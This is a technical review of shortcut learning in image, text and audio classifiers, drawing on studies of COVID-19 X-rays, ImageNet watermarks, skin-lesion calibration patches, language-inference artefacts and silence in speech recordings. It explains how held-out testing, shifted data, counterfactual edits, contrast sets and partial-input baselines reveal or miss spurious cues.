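Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays, and many took their images of infected patients from one source and their images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did the same in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region, also scored high on held-out data and low on the other dataset.

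*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reports AUCs for models trained on two datasets of similar size. One, COVIDx, is a public collection in which image sharpness and contrast differ between infected and uninfected patients. The other came from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, which X-rayed both groups at the same hospitals in the same months.

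| Training data | Held-out data | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who compared the two models on their own held-out data would have chosen the first, even though it did little better than guessing on any other data.

Tests on external data can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in new hospitals as well as in the old ones. If infected patients are more often men in both places, a model that relies partly on sex keeps the accuracy it gains from doing so. The drop in performance therefore reflects only shortcuts that don't work in the new hospitals. The researchers conclude that less than half of their models' performance came from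 signs of the disease, because half disappeared in new hospitals and shared shortcuts probably explain some of the rest.

Zech and colleagues give a similar warning about chest drains. Hospitals everywhere use them, so a model that detects the drain may do well at many hospitals. Testing it on untreated emergency department patients, who don't yet have drains, would reveal far more than testing it on ordinary patients from ten more hospitals.

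### A test set built to break one cue

A tester who suspects a particular cue can construct data in which it fails. HANS is such a test set for language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. In HANS, the second sentence uses only words from the first, but it follows in only half of the pairs. The doctor and lawyer sentences on which McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT differed so much are from HANS.

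The overall HANS score is less informative than the scores on its two halves. A model that answers "follows" whenever the words match gets every pair in one half right and every pair in the other half wrong, so it scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing. HANS covers only cues based on shared words. A model could pass it and still rely on other patterns left by the people who wrote the training sentences, such as the words they chose for sentences that don't follow.

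### The watermark on the cartons

For about a decade, researchers compared vision models by their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported a shortcut that those comparisons had not revealed. Many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. The watermarks are apparently there because carton factories put their names on the photographs.

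ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images, so a search for error slices could have flagged the class. But it would have been very hard to trace the low accuracy to the watermark. Neither the misclassified cartons nor the correctly classified ones had a watermark, so comparing the two groups could not have revealed it. The other 999 classes had no such watermarks either, so the validation set had no images that the network wrongly called cartons because of a watermark.

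Li and colleagues exposed the shortcut by laying a transparent watermark over every validation image, creating a test set they called ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across 19 models, including several versions of CLIP, was 10.7 percentage points. Watermarked images of cartons also appear in a web collection used to train some of these CLIP versions, so a huge training set does not protect a model from the shortcut if the web itself has the same pattern.

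Fixing one shortcut can make another worse. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars for telling city cars from country cars. In training, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. After standard training, the network was 97.6% accurate on data with the training proportions. Accuracy was about 15 points lower when only the background didn't match the car, 11 points lower when only the object didn't, and 69 points lower when neither did. Images where neither matches make up 0.25% of the training distribution, so a random held-out set of 1,000 images would contain two or three.

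The researchers then applied a method that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, but they gave it only background labels. The drop in accuracy from a wrong background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, while the drop from a wrong object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. A developer whose test set shifted only backgrounds would have seen a clear improvement. The evidence for such trade-offs is weaker on ImageNet. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, and the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But the validation set has only 50 cartons, so the six-point difference comes from three images.

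### Does higher accuracy mean fewer problems?

Researchers have tested hundreds of models on both held-out and shifted data, and the models that do better on one usually do better on the other. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, is the basis for a serious objection to worrying about shortcuts. If models commonly gained accuracy from features that fail elsewhere, the models with the highest held-out accuracy should often do worst on shifted data. In a large 2022 study, Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off on any of their datasets, and they advised developers who want robust models to concentrate on held-out accuracy.

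The inference is weaker than it looks, because a rising line only compares models with one another and does not show that any of them is free of the shortcut. Of the 19 models tested on ImageNet-W, the one with the lowest ordinary accuracy (60.1%) was also the least accurate with watermarks (42.8%), and the one with the highest (88.5%) was the most accurate with them (85.4%). Yet adding the watermark raised every model's accuracy on real cartons, by between 8 and 52 percentage points, so all 19 still used the shortcut.

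Shifted test data may also leave the shortcut's correlation with the label intact. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts. The datasets come from real changes of hospital, camera or country, and a correlation that survives such changes may be harmless in practice if a model will face only the same kinds of change. That doesn't reassure a developer whose model will face a different kind. The researchers recommend looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that change correlations which ordinary moves between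 sites do not.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find a trade-off between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new one. They used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals for training tumour detectors. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. For nearly all the networks, further passes slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of models. They also saw inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

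Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off no longer appeared. Held-out accuracy was nearly the same for all the models, while accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out accuracy discards the ones that would show a trade-off. Still, some of the trade-offs are small, and one of the other datasets, Waterbirds, was built to contain a shortcut. The researchers say they can't estimate how common the situation is. The trade-off also isn't inevitable on Camelyon17, since other methods that use more knowledge of the task beat their best models at both the old and the new hospitals.

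### The patients behind the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that accuracy on the line often comes from averaging over very different examples. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the shifted data on which the pattern reverses. It has four steps:

1. Train many different models on the original data, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, and measure each one's held-out accuracy.
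2. Record which of the shifted examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, then search for the subset of that size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their held-out accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen subset size. A correlation of −0.3 or lower counts as a reversal.

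| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue images, first new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Photographs from a different collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue images, second new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
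| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all patients and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, so the smaller sample size alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal also occurred when the models used for the search and for the final measurement had different architectures.

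The percentages can overstate how many patients the better models fail, because the correlation describes the subset as a whole. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", but it need not do worse on every patient in that share. Suppose every model classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and better models do worse on the other 100. The 900 add the same amount to every model's score, so they barely affect the correlation, and all 1,000 can count as a subset with a reversal. The better models could therefore fail far fewer than 55,000 patients.

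Wrong labels could also cause a reversal without any shortcut, because in a task with two classes, a more accurate model disagrees with wrong labels more often. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the most frequently misclassified examples and found correlations near zero, which they take as evidence against general difficulty and label noise. The check is weaker evidence against label noise, since the most misclassified examples need not be the mislabelled ones. The contents of the subsets are better evidence. Subsets of different sizes, found in separate searches, overlapped more than chance would explain. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full data in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, and one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lung was somewhat more common in it (68% against 61%). In the wildlife photographs, the search tended to leave out well-centred bobcats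 in daylight, which resemble the training images, and to select partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

OODSelect therefore undermines the claim that a rising line rules out harmful shortcuts, but it doesn't establish how many such shortcuts exist. It also needs labels for the shifted data and hundreds or thousands of trained models, so it is more useful to people who build test sets than to a developer checking one model.

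### What caused the drop?

Accuracy can fall on new data for many reasons. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each test image by how easily a model confuses it with other classes. Shifted datasets contained more of the confusing images, and this was a major reason for their lower accuracy. But difficulty and shortcuts can overlap. The same paper notes that an image may be confusing because it contains something associated with another class, such as a sea background that suggests a ship.

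Hospitals also differ in which patients they X-ray and how they label the images. In the study by Zech and colleagues, all of the Indiana patients were outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai images came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Such differences can lower a model's score at a new hospital even if the model relies only on the lungs. They can also raise the score, for instance if the new hospital labels its images more carefully.

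DeGrave and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations one at a time. Many infected patients in Spain may have had no visible signs of the disease, so the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs. The drop remained, as it did with simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning quirks of the data. They concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation. That is reasonable, but they could rule out only the alternatives they tested.

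Testing a comparison model on the same new data gives stronger evidence. In the pneumonia experiment, the network trained with equal rates lost 0.007 of AUC in Indiana, while the one trained with the most unequal rates lost 0.258. If Indiana's patients or labels had been the main problem, both networks should have done much worse there. In the COVID-19 case, the Henry Ford model scored at least 0.75 on all three external datasets, so their difficulty can't explain why the COVIDx model did no better than 0.61. This kind of comparison requires building a second training set without the suspected shortcut.

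Even on ImageNet-W, where the only change is a watermark, the drop in accuracy can have several causes. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Most of the loss therefore probably has little to do with cartons, and may occur because the watermark covers part of the object or looks unfamiliar. The pictures of real cartons are better evidence of the shortcut, because the watermark raised accuracy on them from 48% to 88%, when writing across a box should make it harder to recognise.

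## What edited inputs reveal

The watermark test on cartons worked because every marked image had an otherwise identical unmarked version. Two such images form a counterfactual pair, an input and an edited copy that differ in one feature, with the correct label known for both. A developer who suspects that a model relies on the metal token can erase only the token from a chest X-ray and run the model on both versions. The lungs are the same in both, so the correct diagnosis is too, and any change in the output comes from the edit.

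Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the size of the change as

effect = E[*f* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f* | do(*C* = 0)]

where *f* is the predicted probability and *C* is 1 if the feature is present. The "do" means that someone sets the feature instead of selecting inputs that happen to have it. With counterfactual pairs, the effect is the average difference between the model's outputs with and without the feature.

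In one example, a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In training, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When the network had enough training data, recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, even though colour was strongly correlated with orientation.

The measure doesn't require natural counterexamples because the edit creates them. If every pneumonia scan in the training distribution contains the token, removing the token from one creates a scan that never occurs in that distribution. Two models that give the same outputs across the whole distribution can still give different outputs for the edited scan, so the proof that error analysis can't tell them apart doesn't apply.

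*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* connects reliance to harm. Suppose that where the model *h* is used, the shortcut adds no information about the label *y* once the intended feature is known. Let *h̄* be the model's prediction averaged over the shortcut, with the intended feature held fixed. Then

E[(*h* − *y*)²] = E[(*h̄* − *y*)²] + E[(*h* − *h̄*)²]

The last term is the extra error from relying on the shortcut. If the shortcut is present half the time and shifts each prediction by 0.4, predictions fall 0.2 above or below their average, which adds 0.04 to the squared error. But the shortcut adds information on the training distribution, so relying on it can lower the error there.

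### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, retrieved 19,298 images of benign skin lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from a public archive. Colour calibration charts, which look like oval coloured patches, appear in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant images, so the data contain no counterexample to the shortcut of classifying any lesion pictured with a chart as benign.

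The researchers trained a standard network on 80% of the images and edited images from the other 20%. To remove a patch, they used inpainting, in which a second network fills a masked area with plausible pixels. They trained this second network only on images without patches so that it would fill the area with skin. To add a patch, they cut one out of a benign image and pasted it into a malignant one. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

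| Share classified correctly | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Same images, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Same images, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Removing the patch changed the original classifier's predicted probability by an average of 0.268 in absolute value, and changed its answer for 21.1% of the images. Adding a patch to malignant images produced an average absolute change of 0.462 and changed the answer for 69.5% of them. The second result is dangerous because a doctor who photographs a malignant lesion beside a calibration chart would probably get the answer "benign".

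On the held-out images, the original classifier was wrong about 46% of the benign lesions without a patch and almost none of those with one, and an analyst could well notice this error slice. But the retrained classifier has nearly the same gap, although it still gets 99.3% of the patched images right after the patch is removed. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign. The slice therefore looks much the same whether or not the classifier needs the patch, and only the edits distinguish the two cases. The held-out data contained no malignant lesions with patches, so no analysis of those data could have measured the drop from 88.6% to 19.1%.

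The researchers retrained the classifier after replacing every patch in the training images with generated skin. Its results on the ordinary test set were similar to before. Removing patches now changed only 0.6% of its predictions, but adding them still changed 33.5%. Because it was trained without patches, it can't have learned that they mean "benign". Nauta and colleagues think patches may be too unfamiliar for it to classify these images reliably. If so, an edit can change a prediction without any shortcut, and part of the original 69.5% may have a similar cause, even though the original classifier was trained on thousands of patches.

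They could rule out one alternative explanation, that the patches hid something important. When they filled the same areas with generated skin instead, the predictions barely changed. Inpainting random areas of unpatched images also had little effect overall, lowering the share of malignant lesions detected from 90.2% to 87.0%. In a few of these images, the inpainting happened to erase ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer fell. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this archive, so they may be a second shortcut.

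### UNMASK

Nauta and colleagues knew about the patches from earlier research. *UNMASK* automates both the search for suspects and the edits, for text classifiers. Its main test is language inference with three labels, in which the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o receives small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. Each comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after checks and the removal of duplicates.
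2. A statistical test keeps the patterns associated with a label, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on examples set aside for the purpose. The ten patterns with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision go forward.
3. A screening step looks for signs in the classifier's predictions that it uses the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code from the first step confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be.
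5. A paired test compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. The average must fall by more than 3 percentage points, with a result significant at the 1% level.

The procedure confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a related language model, with the same verdicts for all three random seeds. The largest effects came from word overlap. Editing out the three overlap patterns lowered BERT's probability for "follows" by 11 to 15 points. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, each pairing a word such as "no" or "never" in the hypothesis with particular words in the premise. Both models had trained on the same data, so the correlations alone could not have revealed this difference.

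The results on film reviews show the difference between correlation and reliance even more clearly. In each of two review collections, UNMASK found ten patterns strongly associated with the label, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb". Only five patterns in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and the procedure confirmed none of them on BERT. The average shifts were 0.26 and 0.67 points. BERT may still rely on sentiment words, because an edited review has to be as negative as the original, and a classifier that picks up the sentiment from the rest of the review can still give the same answer.

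One negative verdict is less convincing. The language-inference pattern most strongly associated with its label pairs "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. UNMASK rejected this pattern for both models, treating it as a correlation that neither uses. Yet removing it lowered BERT's probability for "contradicts" by 7.4 points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered it by about as much, 7.9 points, and that pattern passed. The verdicts differed because the negation test had 421 pairs and this one had 27. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass.

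A feature can also have a large effect without being a shortcut. On online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns it tested on both models. Removing names of ethnic and religious groups lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by around 50 points, and a classifier clearly shouldn't depend on those names. The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would want a toxicity classifier to take into account. The edits measure how much a model relies on a feature, but whether it should rely on that feature depends on the model's intended use.

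### A screen that needs counterexamples

The screening step brings back the weakness that edits are supposed to avoid. For a pattern *b* associated with label *k*, it calculates how often the classifier predicts *k* when the pattern is present but the correct label is something else:

P(prediction = *k* | *b* present, label ≠ *k*)

The pattern goes on to the editing stage only if this rate is significantly higher than the rate at which the classifier predicts *k* when the pattern is absent. The first rate is calculated only from the shortcut's counterexamples, so if there are none, it is zero divided by zero and the pattern can't pass. An image version of UNMASK would therefore discard the coloured patches before the editing stage, because none of the 2,506 malignant images has one.

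With its default settings, the statistical filter would remove the metal token that matches every diagnosis. It discards any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of the examples with its label, because such a pattern is assumed to be part of the label's definition. Screening also uses the training examples, so a network that has memorised the right answers to the exceptions will look as if it doesn't use the shortcut.

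These filters are easy to leave out. UNMASK describes the limit on frequency as optional, and screening rejected none of the ten language-inference patterns on either model. Screening is meant to avoid wasted editing, but generating all the edits for language inference cost about $7. A developer worried about shortcuts that never fail should edit the inputs first.

### Edits that change the correct answer

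The edits described so far change the suspected shortcut and preserve the label. An older approach does the reverse. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. A worker might replace "one of the worst ever scenes" with "one of the wildest" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8. The film's genre and most of the other words stayed the same.

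A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly labeled 80% of the original test reviews but only 51% of the revised ones, no better than guessing. It relied on words such as "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" for negative ones. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. When the researchers trained the linear classifier on originals and revisions together, it scored 83.7% on the original test reviews and 87.3% on the revised ones. "Horror" no longer helped, because it now appeared equally often with both labels.

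Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, because held-out data can share the training data's accidental patterns. In one language-inference dataset, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, in either the training set or the test set. They recommend that the people who built a dataset edit some of its test examples by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every version right.

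Contrast sets, which consist of edited test examples, are a strict test of shortcuts. A rule that depends only on the unedited parts of an example gives the same answer to both versions. If their labels differ, the rule must get at least one wrong, however accurate it is on the original test set. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals. For many of the datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", since a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody tried.

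Training on such edits has had mixed results. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a hypothesis in which an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". A simple word-counting model trained only on the two versions learns to use only the verb, because every other word appears with both labels. It will miss a change from "two children" to "three children". The number of children is an intended feature, but it looks spurious in this data because the editor left it unchanged.

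They found the same problem in a larger model. After training on 700 language-inference examples and 700 edited versions in which workers had only inserted words, RoBERTa correctly classified 55.0% of test examples made by adding or removing a negation, compared with 69.3% after training on 1,400 unedited examples. The edits also strengthened two known shortcuts, word overlap and negation, because workers tended to make the same kinds of change. To address this with more varied edits, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites by machine in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. In some settings, these rewrites were better training data for sentiment classifiers than the hand-made edits.

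### Finding the feature to edit

Nauta and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that someone must be able to identify the artefact and cut it out of the image. A developer who has never thought about calibration charts therefore won't erase them to test whether the model relies on them.

Edits that change the label partly avoid this problem. The crowd workers didn't need to know that "horror" was a shortcut, only what makes a review negative. But a failed contrast set shows that the model relies on something the editor left alone, without showing what. UNMASK names patterns, but only those that fit into a line of code, which excludes topic, style and most possible image shortcuts.

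A third option is to search automatically for a small but meaningful change to an input that makes the model change its answer. Such a change is called a counterfactual explanation. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) points out that this method can expose reliance on several unwanted features without a list of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a smile classifier. In one portrait, the search altered the mouth to form a smile. In another, it left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier used the watermark.

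Someone still has to look at the pairs and decide which changes are legitimate. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives that job to a person, who sees each image beside its altered copy and accepts or discards it. Most of its experiments replaced the person with a network trained on data without the artificial shortcut, but a developer with an unknown shortcut would not have such a network. Still, judging a pair is much easier than thinking of the watermark unprompted. Once the search has found a suspected shortcut, the developer can add and remove it in many images to measure its average effect.

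### Artefacts and altered labels

An edit often changes more than its target. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), language models edited papers to damage the reasoning in them. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits had the intended effect but that only 79.4% were minimal.

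*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for unintended changes made when inputs are edited. It measures how much a property of a chatbot's reply, such as positive sentiment, affects the score a model gives that reply. Language models asked to change only the sentiment also tend to fix typos. Suppose positive sentiment adds 0.3 points, tidy spelling adds 0.2, and a positive reply with typos scores 1.0. The negative rewrite loses 0.3 but gains 0.2, so it scores 0.9, and sentiment appears to add only 0.1. *RATE* has the language model rewrite the negative version back into a positive one, which is also free of typos and scores 1.2. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0.3.

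The correction works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the property's effect. It would fail if the language model fixed typos only when making a reply more positive. The skin-cancer researchers inpainted random areas of their images, which is a rougher check with the same purpose.

A more serious problem arises when an edit changes the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 of the edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 for language inference. Suppose one edit in ten changes a pair so that the second sentence no longer follows from the first. A perfect classifier would then lower its probability for "follows" from about 100% to about 0% on those pairs, and the average would drop by about 10 points without any shortcut. That drop is within the range of the nine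 effects that UNMASK confirmed on BERT, which run from 6.7 to 15.0 points.

The reviewer, however, counted borderline cases as failures, such as "never" softened to "rarely", and on a lenient reading all 50 labels were still correct. RoBERTa received the same edited sentences as BERT, and its predictions hardly changed for three patterns. Wrong labels should have affected both models, so they probably don't explain BERT's reliance on those three. They could still explain the results for the six patterns where both models' predictions changed. To find out, three people could check the labels of all 1,328 pairs used in the ten tests for about $600, at the 15 cents per check that Kaushik and colleagues paid.

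### Features that occur together

It is hard to edit text so that only one thing changes. One of UNMASK's examples pairs a premise about "all" the temples of certain styles in Nepal with a hypothesis that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples may look like pagodas because "no one" knows how to build them. The edit removed four of the ten patterns at once. When several patterns occur in the same example, UNMASK deliberately removes them together and describes the measured shift as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. The shift is an upper limit only if the other patterns push the prediction in the same direction.

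For the toxic comments, UNMASK also removed one pattern at a time while preserving the others. Nine of the ten patterns still had a clear effect on BERT. The exception was exclamations. Removing them together with other patterns had lowered the probability of toxicity by 24 points, but most of that drop may be due to the other patterns.

Editing features one at a time can instead miss cues that a model uses. If either of two cues is enough for the model, removing only one changes nothing. The results for the pictures of city and country cars were close to this case, because accuracy fell far more when the background and the object were both wrong for the car than when only one was. A developer can test every combination of edits, but this takes four versions of each input for two features and 1,024 for ten.

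Generated images don't necessarily solve the problem, because, as Goyal and colleagues warn, a generator trained on the classifier's own data can pick up the same correlations, so that a request for a bicycle also produces a car. Some features are also spread too widely across an image to erase. In the pneumonia study, most regions of the X-rays were each enough to identify the hospital system, so even a model that depended heavily on the hospital might give the same answer with the metal token removed.

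## Searching the data and the model instead of the errors

The argument about error analysis rules out only conclusions drawn from a model's errors, so a developer can also look for shortcuts in the data or the network itself, without shifted data or edited inputs. Anyone who counted the coloured patches in the skin-lesion archive would have found them only beside benign lesions. Such a count can reveal that a shortcut is available, but not whether a given network relies on it. A developer who has the network might be able to find that out too by inspecting its weights.

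### Training on the wrong part of the input

A developer has to suspect patches before counting them, but a partial-input test doesn't require naming a specific cue. The developer chooses a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine the label, deletes everything else from the training and test examples, trains a new classifier on what remains, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. If the classifier does better than guessing, that part contains a cue to the label. Because the evidence is correct answers, the test most easily detects shortcuts that never fail.

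The best-known result comes from language inference. To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences about it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The label should be hard to predict from the written sentence alone, since it describes how that sentence relates to the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the written sentences without the captions. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommends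 it for every new one.

The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added a word such as "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write something that might be true, they tended to add a purpose, which made the sentence longer. The instructions may have encouraged workers to add purposes, because their example for a caption about two dogs in a field included "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." Few of the cues were common. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, none appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradicting sentences, so an analyst reading examples one at a time could easily have missed them.

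Gururangan and colleagues also used the classifier to divide the SNLI test set. They called an example easy if the classifier got it right without the caption, and hard otherwise. The best of three models trained on both sentences was 93.4% accurate on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, so the hard third of the data contained about two-thirds of the model's mistakes. Dividing the data this way isolates an error slice in ordinary held-out data without anyone having to name the shortcut first. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues, but the gap alone doesn't establish this, because hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons.

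### Diagnosing disease from silence

In speech recordings, the silence is supposed to be uninformative. Ferrer and colleagues recommend training a classifier on the silent parts of the audio, since a result better than chance means something about the recording, such as the microphone or background noise, correlates with the diagnosis. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, cite an earlier study of a well-known Alzheimer's dataset in which silence alone gave nearly 100% accuracy. Jouaiti and Ma ran the test on five other collections, using software to remove the speech and join the remaining segments. The table gives the weighted F1, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1, for one of their three sets of audio features.

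| Dataset and condition | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, impaired articulation (dysarthria) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The fifth collection contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted the recording site instead of a diagnosis. They scored 0.89 using only silence.

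Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of the speakers, which for TORGO means about three people. The TORGO result is still believable, because *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech* (2022) also found that most of the classifiers it tested did at least as well on the non-speech parts as on the speech. The depression result is weaker. About 76% of those participants are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With another set of features, they got 0.66 from the full recordings and 0.67 from silence, which probably means neither contained much the classifier could use.

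According to the NeuroVoz protocol, all participants were recorded with the same equipment in the same conditions, yet the silent parts of the recordings still predicted Parkinson's disease fairly well. The conditions may have been less uniform than the protocol states. But the silent parts also contain breathing and pauses, which the disease may affect, and in that case the test detected a symptom rather than a shortcut.

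### A failed test and a successful one

A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a classifier given only part of the input does no better than chance. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. If the caption contained the word A, then B in the other sentence meant that the sentence followed from the caption, F meant that it contradicted the caption, and D meant that it did neither. With other code words in the caption, the meanings of B, D and F were switched around, so each code word on its own occurred equally often with every label. A classifier given only one of the sentences learns nothing from the code, but one given both can get every answer right from the code words.

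The original SNLI has weaker cues of the same type. A version of BERT trained without captions scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the caption raised this to 74.6%, eliminating about 15% of the errors. In one case, the word "camera" was enough for the classifier to reject "The young boy is crying", apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every such test in advance. Ferrer and colleagues give the same warning about audio, where the speech may still carry traces of the recording conditions even if silence predicts nothing after noise reduction.

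Even a successful partial-input test shows only what a new classifier can do when part of the input is withheld. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to forcing a student to cheat by withholding the material needed to solve the problem. They took 300 SNLI examples that a simple model had labelled correctly, most likely with the help of shortcut cues, and rewrote each caption so that the correct label changed. For example, they changed a caption about a girl walking an ox through a green field to one about a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made the statement "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true.

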